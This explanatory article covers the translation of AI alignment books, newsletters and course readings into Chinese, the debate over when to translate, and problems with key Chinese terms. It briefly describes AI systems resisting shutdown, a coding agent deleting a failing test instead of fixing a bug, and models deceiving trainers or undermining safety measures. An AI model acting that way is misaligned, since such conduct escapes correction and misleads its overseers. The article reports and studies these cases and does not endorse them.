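# Translating books and courses on AI alignment into Chinese to build a research field

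## What was translated, and how it reached Chinese readers

AI alignment (对齐 in Chinese) is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the field that studies it. Engineers train a system towards something they can measure, and the system may learn to raise the measure in ways nobody wanted. Researchers expect such mistakes to become harder to spot and reverse as systems grow more capable. Most of the early writing on alignment was in English, and newcomers usually met it through a fairly small canon of popular books, a newsletter, and the reading lists of introductory courses. Since about 2020, commercial publishers, volunteers and Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, have translated parts of that canon into Chinese.

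Much of the enthusiasm for Chinese versions came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Its members use the term "field-building" for work that increases the number and quality of people researching a problem. Their reasoning was roughly that China was investing heavily in AI and its laboratories might produce some of the most capable systems, yet most alignment projects addressed only English speakers, and developers would not work on a problem they had never heard of. They also thought that even people who saw China as a rival had little reason to withhold the ideas, since no government or company gains from a system it cannot steer.

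Some advocates of translation acknowledged a weakness in their case, which was that leading Chinese researchers may read the English literature anyway. At least some clearly knew it. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises on China's national AI policy, wrote an article with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They based their summary of possible remedies on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and noted how little attention the subject got in China. Students and researchers in neighbouring areas probably needed a translation more than scientists of that rank did. In early 2022 a Concordia analyst observed that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (what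 goes on inside it), and not on how to specify the right goal.

### *Human Compatible*

The best-documented translation is 《AI新生》, the Chinese edition of a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Its English-language publisher, Penguin Random House (2020), summarises the book as arguing that people can avoid a conflict between humans and machines if they rethink AI from the ground up. Russell wants to rethink the habit of giving a machine a fixed objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine will sacrifice it, much as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and lost his food and family. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off.

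Russell's alternative is a machine that is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine has reason to conclude that it was about to do something unwelcome, and so to let itself be switched off. *Human Compatible* develops this proposal in the chapter "Provably beneficial AI". The next chapter, "Complications: us", follows because people are inconsistent and often disagree with one another. The book is useful for prospective researchers to read early because it sets out a technical programme as well as a warning.

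CITIC Press, the publishing arm of the state-owned CITIC Group, released the Chinese edition in September 2020, about eleven months after the English one. The next month, an English-speaking admirer of the book wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed alignment, that there seemed to be no Chinese translation and asked what was preventing one.

Kaj Sotala, another member, explained how books usually get translated. A local publisher decides that the book will make money, buys the rights for its language from the original publisher or the author, whichever kept them, and then hires a translator. An outsider who wants a translation therefore doesn't need to find a translator first. The sensible first step was to contact Viking, the Penguin imprint that had published Russell's book in English, and ask whether anyone was already negotiating. If nobody was, the outsider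 could try to interest a Chinese publisher, perhaps by promising to buy 1,000 copies and give them away.

Caroline Jeanmaire replied that CITIC had published the book the month before. This minor exchange shows how little some would-be supporters knew about the Chinese book market. If the questioner had commissioned a translation without asking on the forum, it would have duplicated a finished book and infringed CITIC's rights.

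The Japanese edition has the same title, 『AI新生』, so a search for it can return either edition. Nobuhiko Matsui translated the Japanese edition for the Tokyo publisher Misuzu Shobo in 2021, according to *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. CHAI also lists Turkish and Korean editions from 2021 and a Ukrainian one from 2020, so the Chinese edition was among the early translations.

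Two prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, endorsed 《AI新生》. Zhang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading AI laboratories, and discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell in a public dialogue at a major Chinese AI conference. The Concordia analyst dated the endorsements to 2021, which would put them after the book's release. They gave Russell's argument the approval of people whom Chinese students of AI already knew, which a foreign advocate could not supply. The endorsements show that Huang and Zhang thought the book worth reading, but they are weak evidence that either agreed with it or would direct money or staff towards the problem.

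It is less clear who else supported the edition. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, the China-focused EA network gpcn writes that the growing number of people working on China and global priorities "helped to support" the Chinese versions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. gpcn does not specify the kind of support, which could have been money, introductions to a publisher, comments on a draft or help with publicity. The claim is plausible, but Russell is a prominent author and publishers in at least four other languages took up the book soon afterwards, so it might well have found a Chinese publisher through the ordinary book trade.

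### *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice*

Russell set out one proposal, whereas Brian Christian, a science writer, covered people working on many. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) starts with failures that had already happened, such as software that picked up gender bias from old résumés and risk scores that appear to treat Black and White defendants differently, then turns to systems that might one day escape correction. Its nine chapters run from "Representation" and "Fairness" through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to "Imitation", "Inference" and "Uncertainty". Christian tells most of it through conversations with researchers. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) names sixteen of the centre's own researchers whose work appears in the book, including Russell, so the two books draw on a good deal of the same research.

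The books help build the field in different ways. A machine-learning student who finds talk of superhuman machines far-fetched can start with Christian's discussion of biased classifiers and still reach the question Russell asks.

The Chinese edition is titled 《人机对齐》, literally "human–machine alignment". Its history is much less certain than that of 《AI新生》. Hunan Science and Technology Press probably published it in 2023, in a translation by Tang Lu (唐璐), but these details are unconfirmed and need checking against the copyright page. Concordia's involvement is also unconfirmed. Christian lectured for Concordia in 2022, so they may have been in contact about the book, but the lecture isn't evidence that Concordia helped with the translation.

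*The Precipice* (《危崖》), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is only partly about AI. Ord surveys the risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and ranks AI that does not share human aims as the largest. The book gives readers a reason to care about alignment but few technical ideas to work on. The same is largely true of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, which was also available in Chinese by 2022.

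### The *Alignment Newsletter*

Books on alignment date quickly, so students also needed a way to follow current research. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* provided one in English. Shah started it in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley and continued it after moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each issue summarised new papers and added an opinion, usually Shah's own. By May 2022 it had more than 2,600 subscribers.

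Volunteers associated with Xiaohu Zhu, the founder of a small alignment research group called CSAGI, translated the newsletter into Chinese. As of 2022, new translations were published directly on the newsletter's English-language website, and Zhu reported that the Chinese series had caught up with the English one. Bilingual readers could easily compare a translation with its original, but Chinese readers who did not know English had to find an English-language site first. It is unclear when the translations stopped or how many people read them.

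Zhu's circumstances suggest how fragile this work is. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous forum writer, reported in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that only one group in China was doing technical alignment work, and that its founder was paying for everything personally after failing to navigate the Western non-profit funding system. Lao Mein later identified the group as CSAGI, whose website had by then been dead for some time. The money troubles concerned the group's research rather than the newsletter itself, but a translation that depends on one unpaid organiser will suffer when that person runs out of money or time.

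Lao Mein was also scathing about the audience, reporting that most participants in the Chinese EA and AI safety forums they looked through were expatriates or lived outside China, and that most posts were in English. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, and it covers forums rather than newsletter readers. But the newsletter's Chinese issues, awkwardly placed on an English website, fit the same pattern, in which volunteers find it easiest to reach people already connected to the English-speaking community.

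Individuals still translate alignment research on their own. One engineer has posted an annotated Chinese version of *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a research article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* examines whether a model behaves better in new situations after learning the reasons for good conduct than after only seeing examples of it. In the notes, the engineer highlights the finding that 3 million tokens (word fragments) of training text about difficult advice improved the model's behavior as much as 84 million tokens of artificial test scenarios. No commercial publisher would take on an article of this length, and the model would be out of date by the time a publisher had bought the rights.

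### Concordia AI, its lectures and the course readings

Concordia began under the name Concordia Consulting (安远咨询) and was active by early 2022. Its founder, Brian Tse, had studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. According to *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, and has co-edited a volume on AI governance for Tongji University Press. Translation was part of Tse's work from early on. In *Brian Tse*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) credits Tse with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's statement of its principles for developing AGI, and with advising several unnamed AI authors on publishing in China.

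In 2022 Concordia finished what it described as the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Shah, Tegmark and Christian, all three of whom had work in the canon, and three researchers:

- Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback
- David Krueger, who worked on machine learning at Cambridge
- Jacob Steinhardt, who did so at Berkeley

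Concordia translated a number of alignment works from English to publicise the series, choosing texts that would bring people to it. Readers could then attend and hear from people in the field. Concordia did not report attendance in its own short account of the series, so the size of the audience is unknown.

The English-language model for a full course was AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading programme with a curriculum by Richard Ngo. A group in Cambridge ran it online, and BlueDot Impact later took it over. One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants joined discussion groups with people of similar background, and the organisers expected the course to be most useful to those with training in mathematics, computer science or machine learning.

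In 2022 an EA Forum member asked whether the course had a Mandarin equivalent. People replied with the translated books, the newsletter and Concordia's lectures, but nobody pointed to a Chinese curriculum. The confirmed Chinese material is still piecemeal and includes the books, the newsletter issues and the individual works that Concordia translated around its lectures. A complete Chinese version of the course may have appeared since, but this is unconfirmed.

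Students in Beijing could also study the subject through *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a short course that the city's institute for mathematical sciences offered in April 2025. Tsinghua University advertised it to graduate students and professionals with experience in machine learning. It covered how language models work, their weaknesses under attack, and recent advances in alignment. The course was not a translation, and its announcement was in English, so it does not count as course material in Chinese. It does suggest that students might now use local teaching instead of a translated reading list, or that local courses might use such a list.

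Concordia's work has since moved well beyond its early translations. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its English-language newsletter, Concordia AI listed support for AI safety communities in China among its activities, along with expert advice and international cooperation, and said that it took no money from any government or political group. Unlike the lectures, which were for a Chinese audience, the newsletter covers the work of Chinese officials and researchers for English readers. Lao Mein, in the same assessment, had described Concordia as the only significant AI safety group in China and said it worked only on field-building.

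Concordia AI once looked for Chinese readers for Western texts, but by late 2026 it was writing its own with a Chinese laboratory. The 2026 listings in its *AI Safety in China* include an annual report on Chinese AI safety, a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and a forum in Shanghai with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from November 2026, covers how to manage the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. Its contributors were five Concordia staff and three people from the Chinese model developer Z.AI.

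### How the routes compare

The works above reached Chinese readers through a publisher, volunteers or an organiser. The table shows what each route requires of someone who wants a text in Chinese. Some entries, particularly those on readership, are judgements based on how the work was done, because no sales or reader numbers are available.

| | Publisher | Volunteers | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
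| Main example | 《AI新生》 | *Alignment Newsletter* | Concordia's lectures and readings |
| Cost | The publisher pays and hopes to recover it from sales | Unpaid time | Staff time, for which someone must find funds |
| Speed | About eleven months for Russell; nearly three years for Christian, if the 2023 date is right | Probably days or weeks for a short piece | Depends on the date of the event |
| Control of the text | Mostly the publisher's | The translator's, often with no second reader | The organiser's |
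| Likely readers | General book buyers | People already looking for the subject | Students and researchers whom the organiser can contact |

Going through a publisher is probably good value for a funder when the book has broad appeal, but it means giving up influence. CITIC could decide on the title, the jacket and the translator, while an outside adviser could only make suggestions. A Chinese publisher also has to satisfy the censors, which is a burden for the publisher but saves the advocate from having to work out alone what is safe to print. Volunteers and organisers posting online face a similar problem, because the authorities can block a website.

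Volunteers can translate whatever they like within a week, but nobody checks for poor word choices before the translation is published. An organiser can pay for a second reader and bring the translator, author and audience together in one room, which neither a bookshop nor a website can do. That makes the organiser's route the most promising for producing researchers rather than readers, though it also depends most on a steady funder.

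It also comes closest to what made the Cambridge course work. That course had 25 facilitators for 150 participants, or one for every six. A translator can translate the reading list into Chinese in a few months. Finding 25 people who know the material well enough to lead a discussion in Chinese takes much longer, and it may not have been possible in 2022 because so few people in China were working on alignment.

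## Deciding whether to translate, and what to translate first

People who can lead a discussion in Chinese are scarce, and the best-known argument against rushing to translate is based on a similar shortage. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Benjamin Todd (2018) argued that most translation of effective altruism (EA) writing should wait for people who understood both the ideas and the local culture. Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and had lived in China for almost a year. His post was about EA as a whole, but people later cited it when discussing alignment texts.

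### Todd's case for waiting

Todd worried most about lock-in, the risk that a flawed first presentation of an idea sticks. 80,000 Hours was known for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In 2018, many people still thought this was its main advice, although it had repeatedly said that other careers usually do more good. Old articles stay online, and first impressions are hard to change. A careless translation would waste the fresh start offered by a language with no EA material.

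Working in China also carries a political risk. Todd and Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a career guide from the same year, that the one-party system is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from the grassroots. If the authorities blacklist an organisation, the damage is almost impossible to undo. Blacklisting is worse than making a bad first impression with a misleading article, because a blacklisted organisation can't slowly correct the impression by publishing better articles.

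Todd also thought EA was unusually hard to translate. Some early Chinese terms had unfortunate associations, and the examples were often a poor fit for Chinese readers. English texts often recommend charities working in Africa, but giving abroad is much rarer in China, where the government has barred foreign non-profits from raising funds. Chinese authors make more use of history and ancient quotations, so Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote about concern for all people in around 400 BC, instead of the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer. Todd would wait longer before translating into the languages of more distant cultures. French seemed fairly safe to him, but he would wait longest for Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

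The English texts were going out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill, focused on donations and global health. By 2018 Todd believed that careers and policy often mattered more than donations, and that global catastrophic risks were more urgent than global health.

Finally, Todd doubted that mass outreach worked well in any language, because the media simplify complicated ideas and a few committed people achieve more than many who have only heard of the ideas. For illustration, someone who puts in ten times the effort and directs it ten times as well has 100 times the impact. This reasoning suits research, where a field gains more from one student who spends a career on alignment than from hundreds who once read an article about it.

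Todd proposed starting with conversations instead. An organiser would hold small events and talk to friends, existing members who spoke the language, and people those two groups knew. Once the community had about 100 people, it could start to produce written materials and test them on its own members. It would publish only after a lot of testing, and would release books and podcasts before short articles in the media. Todd wanted these texts to be new where possible, and asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese.

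### How well the arguments hold up

In the comments, David Moss replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity. If a book is out of date, the translator can choose a newer one. Difficulty of translation is a serious objection for Chinese but a much smaller one for German. Small groups also need something to read, so Todd's plan seemed to call for at least a few translations. Moss added that anyone concerned about fidelity (how much of an idea survives when it is passed on) should worry more about new local versions than about translations of a good original.

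Todd admitted that he had treated translation and publicity as one thing, but said that people did the same in practice when they translated a book and released it, or filled a public website with articles. Moss, however, knew several group leaders who wanted translations only for their own members. Todd's worry is still partly justified, since anyone in a private group can repost a file. But a funder can decide on publicity separately, by paying for a translation on the condition that nobody advertises it yet.

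Moss also questioned whether waiting would remove the risk of lock-in, since the next version of the ideas would need revising too. An organiser who waited would get somewhat better texts, but only after several years without any.

The German-speaking groups had tried translating early. Jonas Vollmer, who had led the foundation behind much of that work, agreed with Todd and regretted several avoidable mistakes. Books by MacAskill and Singer had come out in German, while much of the more advanced writing existed only in English. It was then hard to persuade people that EA was more than donating or putting Singer's philosophy into practice, and many press articles brought up Singer's views on infanticide. This is the best evidence for lock-in in the discussion because it comes from a real attempt in another language. It also suggests that translating only two introductions is a bad plan, since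 German readers got the early ideas without the later ones that might have corrected them.

An organiser of the Czech EA group drew the opposite lesson from the group's success, and warned that people told to wait may lose interest or take other work. Todd pointed out that the group had started with core members who already knew the English material. The organiser agreed that China was an extreme case, so the Czech group's success is weak evidence that moving quickly would be safe there.

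Todd's evidence for personal contact was a survey in which members of the EA community had most often joined through another person's referral, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of those members could probably read the books or websites their friends recommended, which a Chinese reader without good English could not do. One commenter also noted that there had been little mass publicity in recent years, which would by itself explain why few people had joined through it.

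Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, made the comment that bears most directly on China. Wang broadly agreed with Todd but thought a small core of professionally translated texts could still be useful, because ideas are hard to retain without anything written down. But Wang added that the most likely early members were students at elite universities and urban professionals, who would have no trouble reading English. Wang had no firm view on which consideration mattered more.

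Wang also raised the risk of government monitoring, which Todd had missed. As far as Wang knew, the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told Wang that police monitored their activities, limited gatherings to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed the missionaries. Wang didn't know whether this was still true or would apply to EA. If it did, the personal contact that Todd recommended as the safe option could be riskier than a book from a Chinese publisher, which has at least been through official channels.

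Another commenter suggested testing translations in Taiwan first. A trial there could show whether readers understood a text, but it would reveal little about how the mainland authorities would react. Mainland readers might also find the trial version online, and the trial could then itself cause lock-in.

Todd later became more favourable to expansion. In a January 2022 comment, Todd still wanted a capable native-language team to come first, followed by heavy investment, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. The network gpcn similarly thought it still wise to avoid broad outreach that loses the nuance of the ideas, but reported that some people were planning further translations. 80,000 Hours has also become more favourable, and its *China-related AI safety and governance* lists advising on translation and publication among the promising careers in the area.

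### Does the case apply to alignment?

In October 2020, Thomas Kwa applied Todd's argument to alignment in a reply to *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible*. Kwa had spoken to someone in EA Hong Kong who followed the Chinese translations, and thought that EA-style AI safety was just as niche and easy to garble. Kwa also noted that Todd had made an exception for books, academic articles and specialist podcasts, which covers Russell's book.

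Kwa's comparison fits some of Todd's arguments better than others. Technical subjects are probably easier to translate. A reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, works the same way in China as in the US, and Chinese students of machine learning already have a word for it. Translators don't need to replace technical examples with ones from Chinese philosophers such as Mozi. Passages about human values or the long-term future, where alignment writing is closest to EA, are harder to translate.

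Alignment texts become dated faster than essays on the ethics of giving, which can last for decades. Russell and Christian both finished their books before chatbots came into wide use. Unless translators plan for revisions from the start, the Chinese version of a reading list will soon be out of date.

Lock-in was a stronger argument in 2018 than it is now, because Todd was imagining a country where few people had heard of the ideas. According to 80,000 Hours, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and an alignment group at Peking University now publish research on the safety of advanced systems, and a 2025 Chinese governance framework identifies loss of human control as a serious threat. A poor translation could still confuse beginners, but it would now compete with good Chinese work, so it would no longer determine how everyone discusses the ideas.

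The political risk is different for alignment, and not obviously smaller. Technical readings aren't appeals to join a movement, so they should arouse less suspicion than EA essays. But AI is a strategic priority for the Chinese government, and officials could mistake a large foreign programme to promote safety research for an attempt to slow China's progress in AI. That could hurt Chinese researchers who had nothing to do with the programme. A modest project run by Chinese organisers, using texts that Chinese researchers have asked for, is less likely to raise that suspicion.

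### Open Philanthropy's choice of languages

By August 2022, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), one of the main funders of alignment work, had decided against waiting to translate into most languages. It offered to pay bilingual people to translate or to supervise professional translators. Rose and Waldmann (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author. They reasoned that translating is easier than writing, and that a translator can use hindsight to pick the one piece in ten, or in a hundred, that turned out best. They admitted that translations still have to be distributed, and that readers without English may struggle to turn their interest into work.

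They agreed with Todd that quality matters and that translation goes best with work on the ground, but didn't think either was a reason to keep waiting in languages such as French, Spanish or Japanese. They shared Todd's caution only for languages where the politics are difficult. They didn't name any, and they encouraged people with expertise in those languages to apply anyway.

Their list of thirteen languages they were keen to fund did not include Chinese. The omission is striking because the list did include Japanese, Russian and Arabic, the other three languages that Todd had wanted to put off longest. But the call was open to most languages with more than five million speakers, and when a reader asked about Hindi, which was also missing, Rose answered that the list wasn't meant to rule anything out. Another reader suggested Mandarin and apparently got no reply.

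Hindi later received funding. Open Philanthropy's page about its translation grants, last updated in April 2025, lists Hindi but not Chinese. The funder may have turned down Chinese applications as too risky, received none that were good enough, or supported Chinese work in some other way. Someone with a good Chinese project should ask the funder directly.

### Which texts to translate first

Rose and Waldmann chose texts partly by their track record, giving priority to those that respondents to the funder's survey said had influenced them. Their examples included the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings, Robert Miles's videos on AI safety, and general EA material such as the *Effective Altruism Handbook*. They left out books because a translator has to work with the publisher, though they thought books might be very valuable. A track record in English is useful evidence, but it comes from people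 the English texts had already reached, and Chinese engineers may respond to different texts.

The forum member who asked in 2022 about a Mandarin version of AGI Safety Fundamentals wanted to put alignment well ahead of EA. A proposal to translate EA writing had just won a prize from the Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker, but jskatt objected in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* (2022) that the proposal covered only general ideas. A reader who starts from a wish to do good must first come to like EA, then decide that alignment is important, and then want to work on it.

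Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in five takes each step. Of 1,000 people who start with a general essay, 200 come to like EA, 40 of those decide that alignment is important, and 8 of those want to work on it. Of 1,000 who start with an introduction to alignment, 200 decide it is important and 40 of those want to work on it. Because of the extra step, the general essay would need five times as many readers to produce the same number of people who want to work on alignment.

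A project that aims to produce alignment researchers should translate general effective altruism (EA) writing last. Such writing might attract researchers, since more people care about doing good than about machine learning, and those who arrive through EA may be more determined to work on the most dangerous problems. But jskatt was right that people can see why a powerful system with the wrong goal is dangerous without accepting EA's views on charity or the far future. jskatt also thought alignment texts might carry less risk than EA ones. Lao Mein went further and called importing the whole Western package of EA, rationality and AI safety "both unnecessary and detrimental".

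The choice between popular books and research papers depends on the reader. In 2022 Vael Gates ran a pilot study with Collin Burns in which 28 machine-learning researchers, drawn at random from authors at three major conferences, rated introductory texts on AI safety. They preferred texts written for their own field, which tended to be technical and written by other machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical ones. The sample was small, and researchers who like a text may not change their research because of it.

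Papers should not come first in the queue for translation, because established researchers are not the readers who most need a Chinese version, and beginners need explanations and exercises along with the papers. Even beginners may manage the reading in English. 80,000 Hours noted in 2018 that Chinese students have to study English and that many read it much better than they speak it. For these students, an English reading list with discussion in Chinese could be worth more than a translated list with no discussion.

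Reports of experiments may also be worth translating before essays. To be persuaded by an essay, readers must accept a chain of reasoning about future systems, often from an author they have no reason to trust. If an experiment shows an existing model deceiving its trainers, engineers can repeat it on a model of their own, and distrust between countries matters less when they can check the result themselves. Chinese scientists have already responded to such evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that participants in a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, including leading Chinese AI scientists, agreed that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. Their agreement doesn't prove that experiments persuade better than essays, and readers who have seen only the experiments may not know what to work on next. A short experimental report followed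 by an explanation of the open problems would address both concerns.

### A procedure for deciding

Someone with a text in mind can settle most of this in four steps, and should be willing to stop at any of them.

1. Pick a reader specific enough to go and meet, such as a second-year graduate student in machine learning at a Beijing university. Ask several of them whether they have read the English original and what stopped them. If the answer isn't the language, spend the money on something else.
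2. Decide what the reader should be able to do afterwards, such as join a discussion group or choose a thesis topic. If there is no group to join and no supervisor to approach, start there.
3. Choose the text to fit that purpose. A popular book suits someone who has never met the problem, an experimental report suits a sceptical engineer, and course readings with exercises suit a student who is ready to begin.
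4. Decide on publicity last, and separately. Try the draft on a small group, then ask people already doing this work in China whether and where to publish it. If they think it could cause trouble for others in the field, keep it within the group, however good the translation is.

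## Keeping the meaning in Chinese

A draft can read smoothly in Chinese and still give readers the wrong idea. Much of the risk comes from a few key terms, because readers already know them from other settings and assume they mean the same thing here.

### Alignment and safety

对齐 (duìqí), the standard word for alignment, literally means "to line up evenly". It is also the word for lining up text with a margin in a word processor, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. The English word has similar everyday senses, so the translation loses little. *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey written in Chinese, defines alignment in terms of both human intentions and human values.

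It is hard to trace how 对齐 became standard or which early renderings it displaced. Its main competitor now is the longer term 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí), "value alignment". Gan and Peng, in *人工智能价值对齐的目标*, define this as ensuring that AI agents pursue the same values as people, which leaves out intentions. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug goes against the user's intention, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of values. A student who meets only 价值对齐 could take the whole subject for moral philosophy. Gan and Peng do treat it as moral philosophy, and argue that AI should be aligned with "natural justice", which they explain through the theory of repeated games.

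Another candidate is 一致性 (yízhìxìng), "consistency", which Chinese authors often use when they explain what alignment means. It would make a poor name for the field, because engineers already use it to mean agreement between copies of the same data.

The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (ānquán), also means "security", so 人工智能安全 can mean preventing an AI system from causing harm or protecting it from hackers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated 安全 as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a partial translation of a report from a Chinese state research institute. The report uses 安全 for attacks that get around a model's safeguards, black-market hacking tools, floods of low-quality content and "value alignment lapses". A Chinese reader told only that someone works on 安全 can't tell which of these problems that person works on.

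The confusion between safety and security also affects English readers. The 2021 article on AGI by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues has "Security Risks" in its English title, so someone searching for "AGI safety" could easily miss it. Nuclear regulators solved the same problem by keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (ānbǎo) for security. But 安保 makes most people think of guards, so an alignment translator would probably do better to spell out the danger at first use, for example as "the risk of losing control of AI".

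### Existential risk and effective altruism

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the dangers he describes existential risks. One Chinese translation is 生存危机 (shēngcún wēijī), literally "survival crisis". Todd pointed out in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that this resembles 生化危机 (shēnghuà wēijī), "biochemical crisis", the Chinese name of the video game *Resident Evil*. The terms differ by only one character, which makes a serious subject sound like a zombie story.

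Another problem with the rendering is that a crisis is usually already happening, while a risk may never come about. 生存风险 (shēngcún fēngxiǎn), "survival risk", avoids both faults. Ji and colleagues use 灭绝风险 (mièjué fēngxiǎn), "extinction risk", when they report a public statement by AI experts. That term is clear and correct for extinction, but it doesn't cover a future in which people survive with no say over what happens to them.

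Todd found three faults in 有效利他主义 (yǒuxiào lìtā zhǔyì), the first Chinese name for effective altruism. The word for altruism, 利他, implied a lot of self-sacrifice. The phrase sounded obviously foreign. And because 主义 is the "-ism" in the Chinese words for socialism and communism, it also sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome.

Translators should not add 主义 (zhǔyì, "-ism") to 对齐 (duìqí, "alignment"). Chen's *AI 时代的数智治理* does this when it contrasts "effective accelerationism" with 超级对齐主义 (chāojí duìqí zhǔyì, "super-alignment-ism") as rival philosophies of technology. The suffix makes alignment sound like a doctrine, and a student might want to work on a research problem without joining one.

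### What the two titles keep

The title *Human Compatible* has no neat equivalent in Chinese. 《AI新生》 (AI xīnshēng) means "AI's new life" or "AI reborn". It loses both compatibility and the "problem of control" in the English subtitle, but suggests Russell's wish to rebuild AI on a new basis. Booksellers list a Chinese subtitle about cracking the code of human–machine coexistence, which restores some of the original meaning. Of the editions listed by CHAI, the Ukrainian one has the most literal title, which includes both "Compatible with Humans" and the problem of control. The Korean title is a question about how to make AI that coexists with people.

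The Chinese title of Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, 《人机对齐》 (rénjī duìqí, "human–machine alignment"), keeps "alignment" but drops "problem". It also leaves open who should adjust to whom. The reverse reading is plausible, since Sun and Wang's *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* coined a term for "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from machines to people. The Chinese subtitle that booksellers give, about getting AI to learn human values, makes the intended direction clear.

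These are comments on the covers only. Neither book seems to have received a published review that checks the Chinese text against the English.

### One idea in two versions

One principle in *Human Compatible* is that the machine "is initially uncertain" about people's preferences. Russell's whole proposal, including the argument about the off switch, depends on this principle. The two versions below are illustrations, not quotations from 《AI新生》.

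- **Technical:** 机器最初对人类偏好具有不确定性。 (Jīqì zuìchū duì rénlèi piānhào jùyǒu bùquèdìngxìng.) Literally, "The machine initially has uncertainty regarding human preferences."
- **Everyday:** 机器一开始并不知道人想要什么。 (Jīqì yī kāishǐ bìng bù zhīdào rén xiǎng yào shénme.) Literally, "At first the machine does not know what people want."

The technical version uses the terms that a Chinese student of economics or statistics would expect. But 不确定性 can mean "unpredictability" as well as "uncertainty". If a later sentence shortens the phrase to 机器的不确定性, "the machine's uncertainty", many readers will think the machine behaves unpredictably. They would then take the uncertainty for a fault that engineers should remove, although Russell wants it built in as a safeguard.

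人类 (rénlèi), "humankind", is also slightly inaccurate. It can suggest that everyone shares a single set of preferences, whereas Russell devotes a chapter to how people disagree.

Nobody would misread the everyday version that way, but it loses the idea of degrees of belief. Suppose a household robot estimates a 90% chance that its owner wants the papers on the floor tidied away, and a 10% chance that they are in a deliberate order. It then has good reason to ask before touching them. A machine that simply "does not know" has no such basis for deciding when to ask. 想要 ("want") also suggests what someone would like right now, while Russell's "preferences" include how people want their whole lives to go.

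A better version might be 机器一开始并不确定每个人的偏好是什么 (jīqì yī kāishǐ bìng bù quèdìng měi ge rén de piānhào shì shénme), "At first the machine is not sure what each person's preferences are." It keeps the technical word for preferences and makes clear that the machine is the one that is unsure. A translator who follows English grammar may miss this version, because academic writers in English prefer nouns. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), for example, uses the phrase "the machine's uncertainty" about its true objective.

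### Errors in a published translation

An older text shows how such mistakes get into print. Yudkowsky (2006), in *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, warns that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. The Chinese version is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its most famous line survives nearly intact: the AI doesn't hate you or "like" you (the English has "love"), but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Other passages did worse:

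- The English says that all people run the same engine under their hoods, as cars do. The Chinese puts the engine under their 头巾 (tóujīn), or headscarves.
- The "halting problem" is a famous result about what computers cannot work out, and its Chinese name is 停机问题 (tíngjī wèntí). The translator wrote "this daunting problem" instead, so the sentence lost the reason for its claim.
- Nick Bostrom counts the loss of part of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. The Chinese definition requires the loss of all potential for intelligent life.
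- Bostrom's types of catastrophe include "shrieks", "whimpers" and "crunches". The translator spelled these out by sound, as if they were surnames, and "shriek" became 史瑞克 (Shǐruìkè), the Chinese name of the cartoon ogre Shrek.
- Yudkowsky (2006) wrote "Friendly" with a capital letter to mark a technical sense. The Chinese text repeats the promise to capitalise 友好 (yǒuhǎo), but Chinese has no capital letters.

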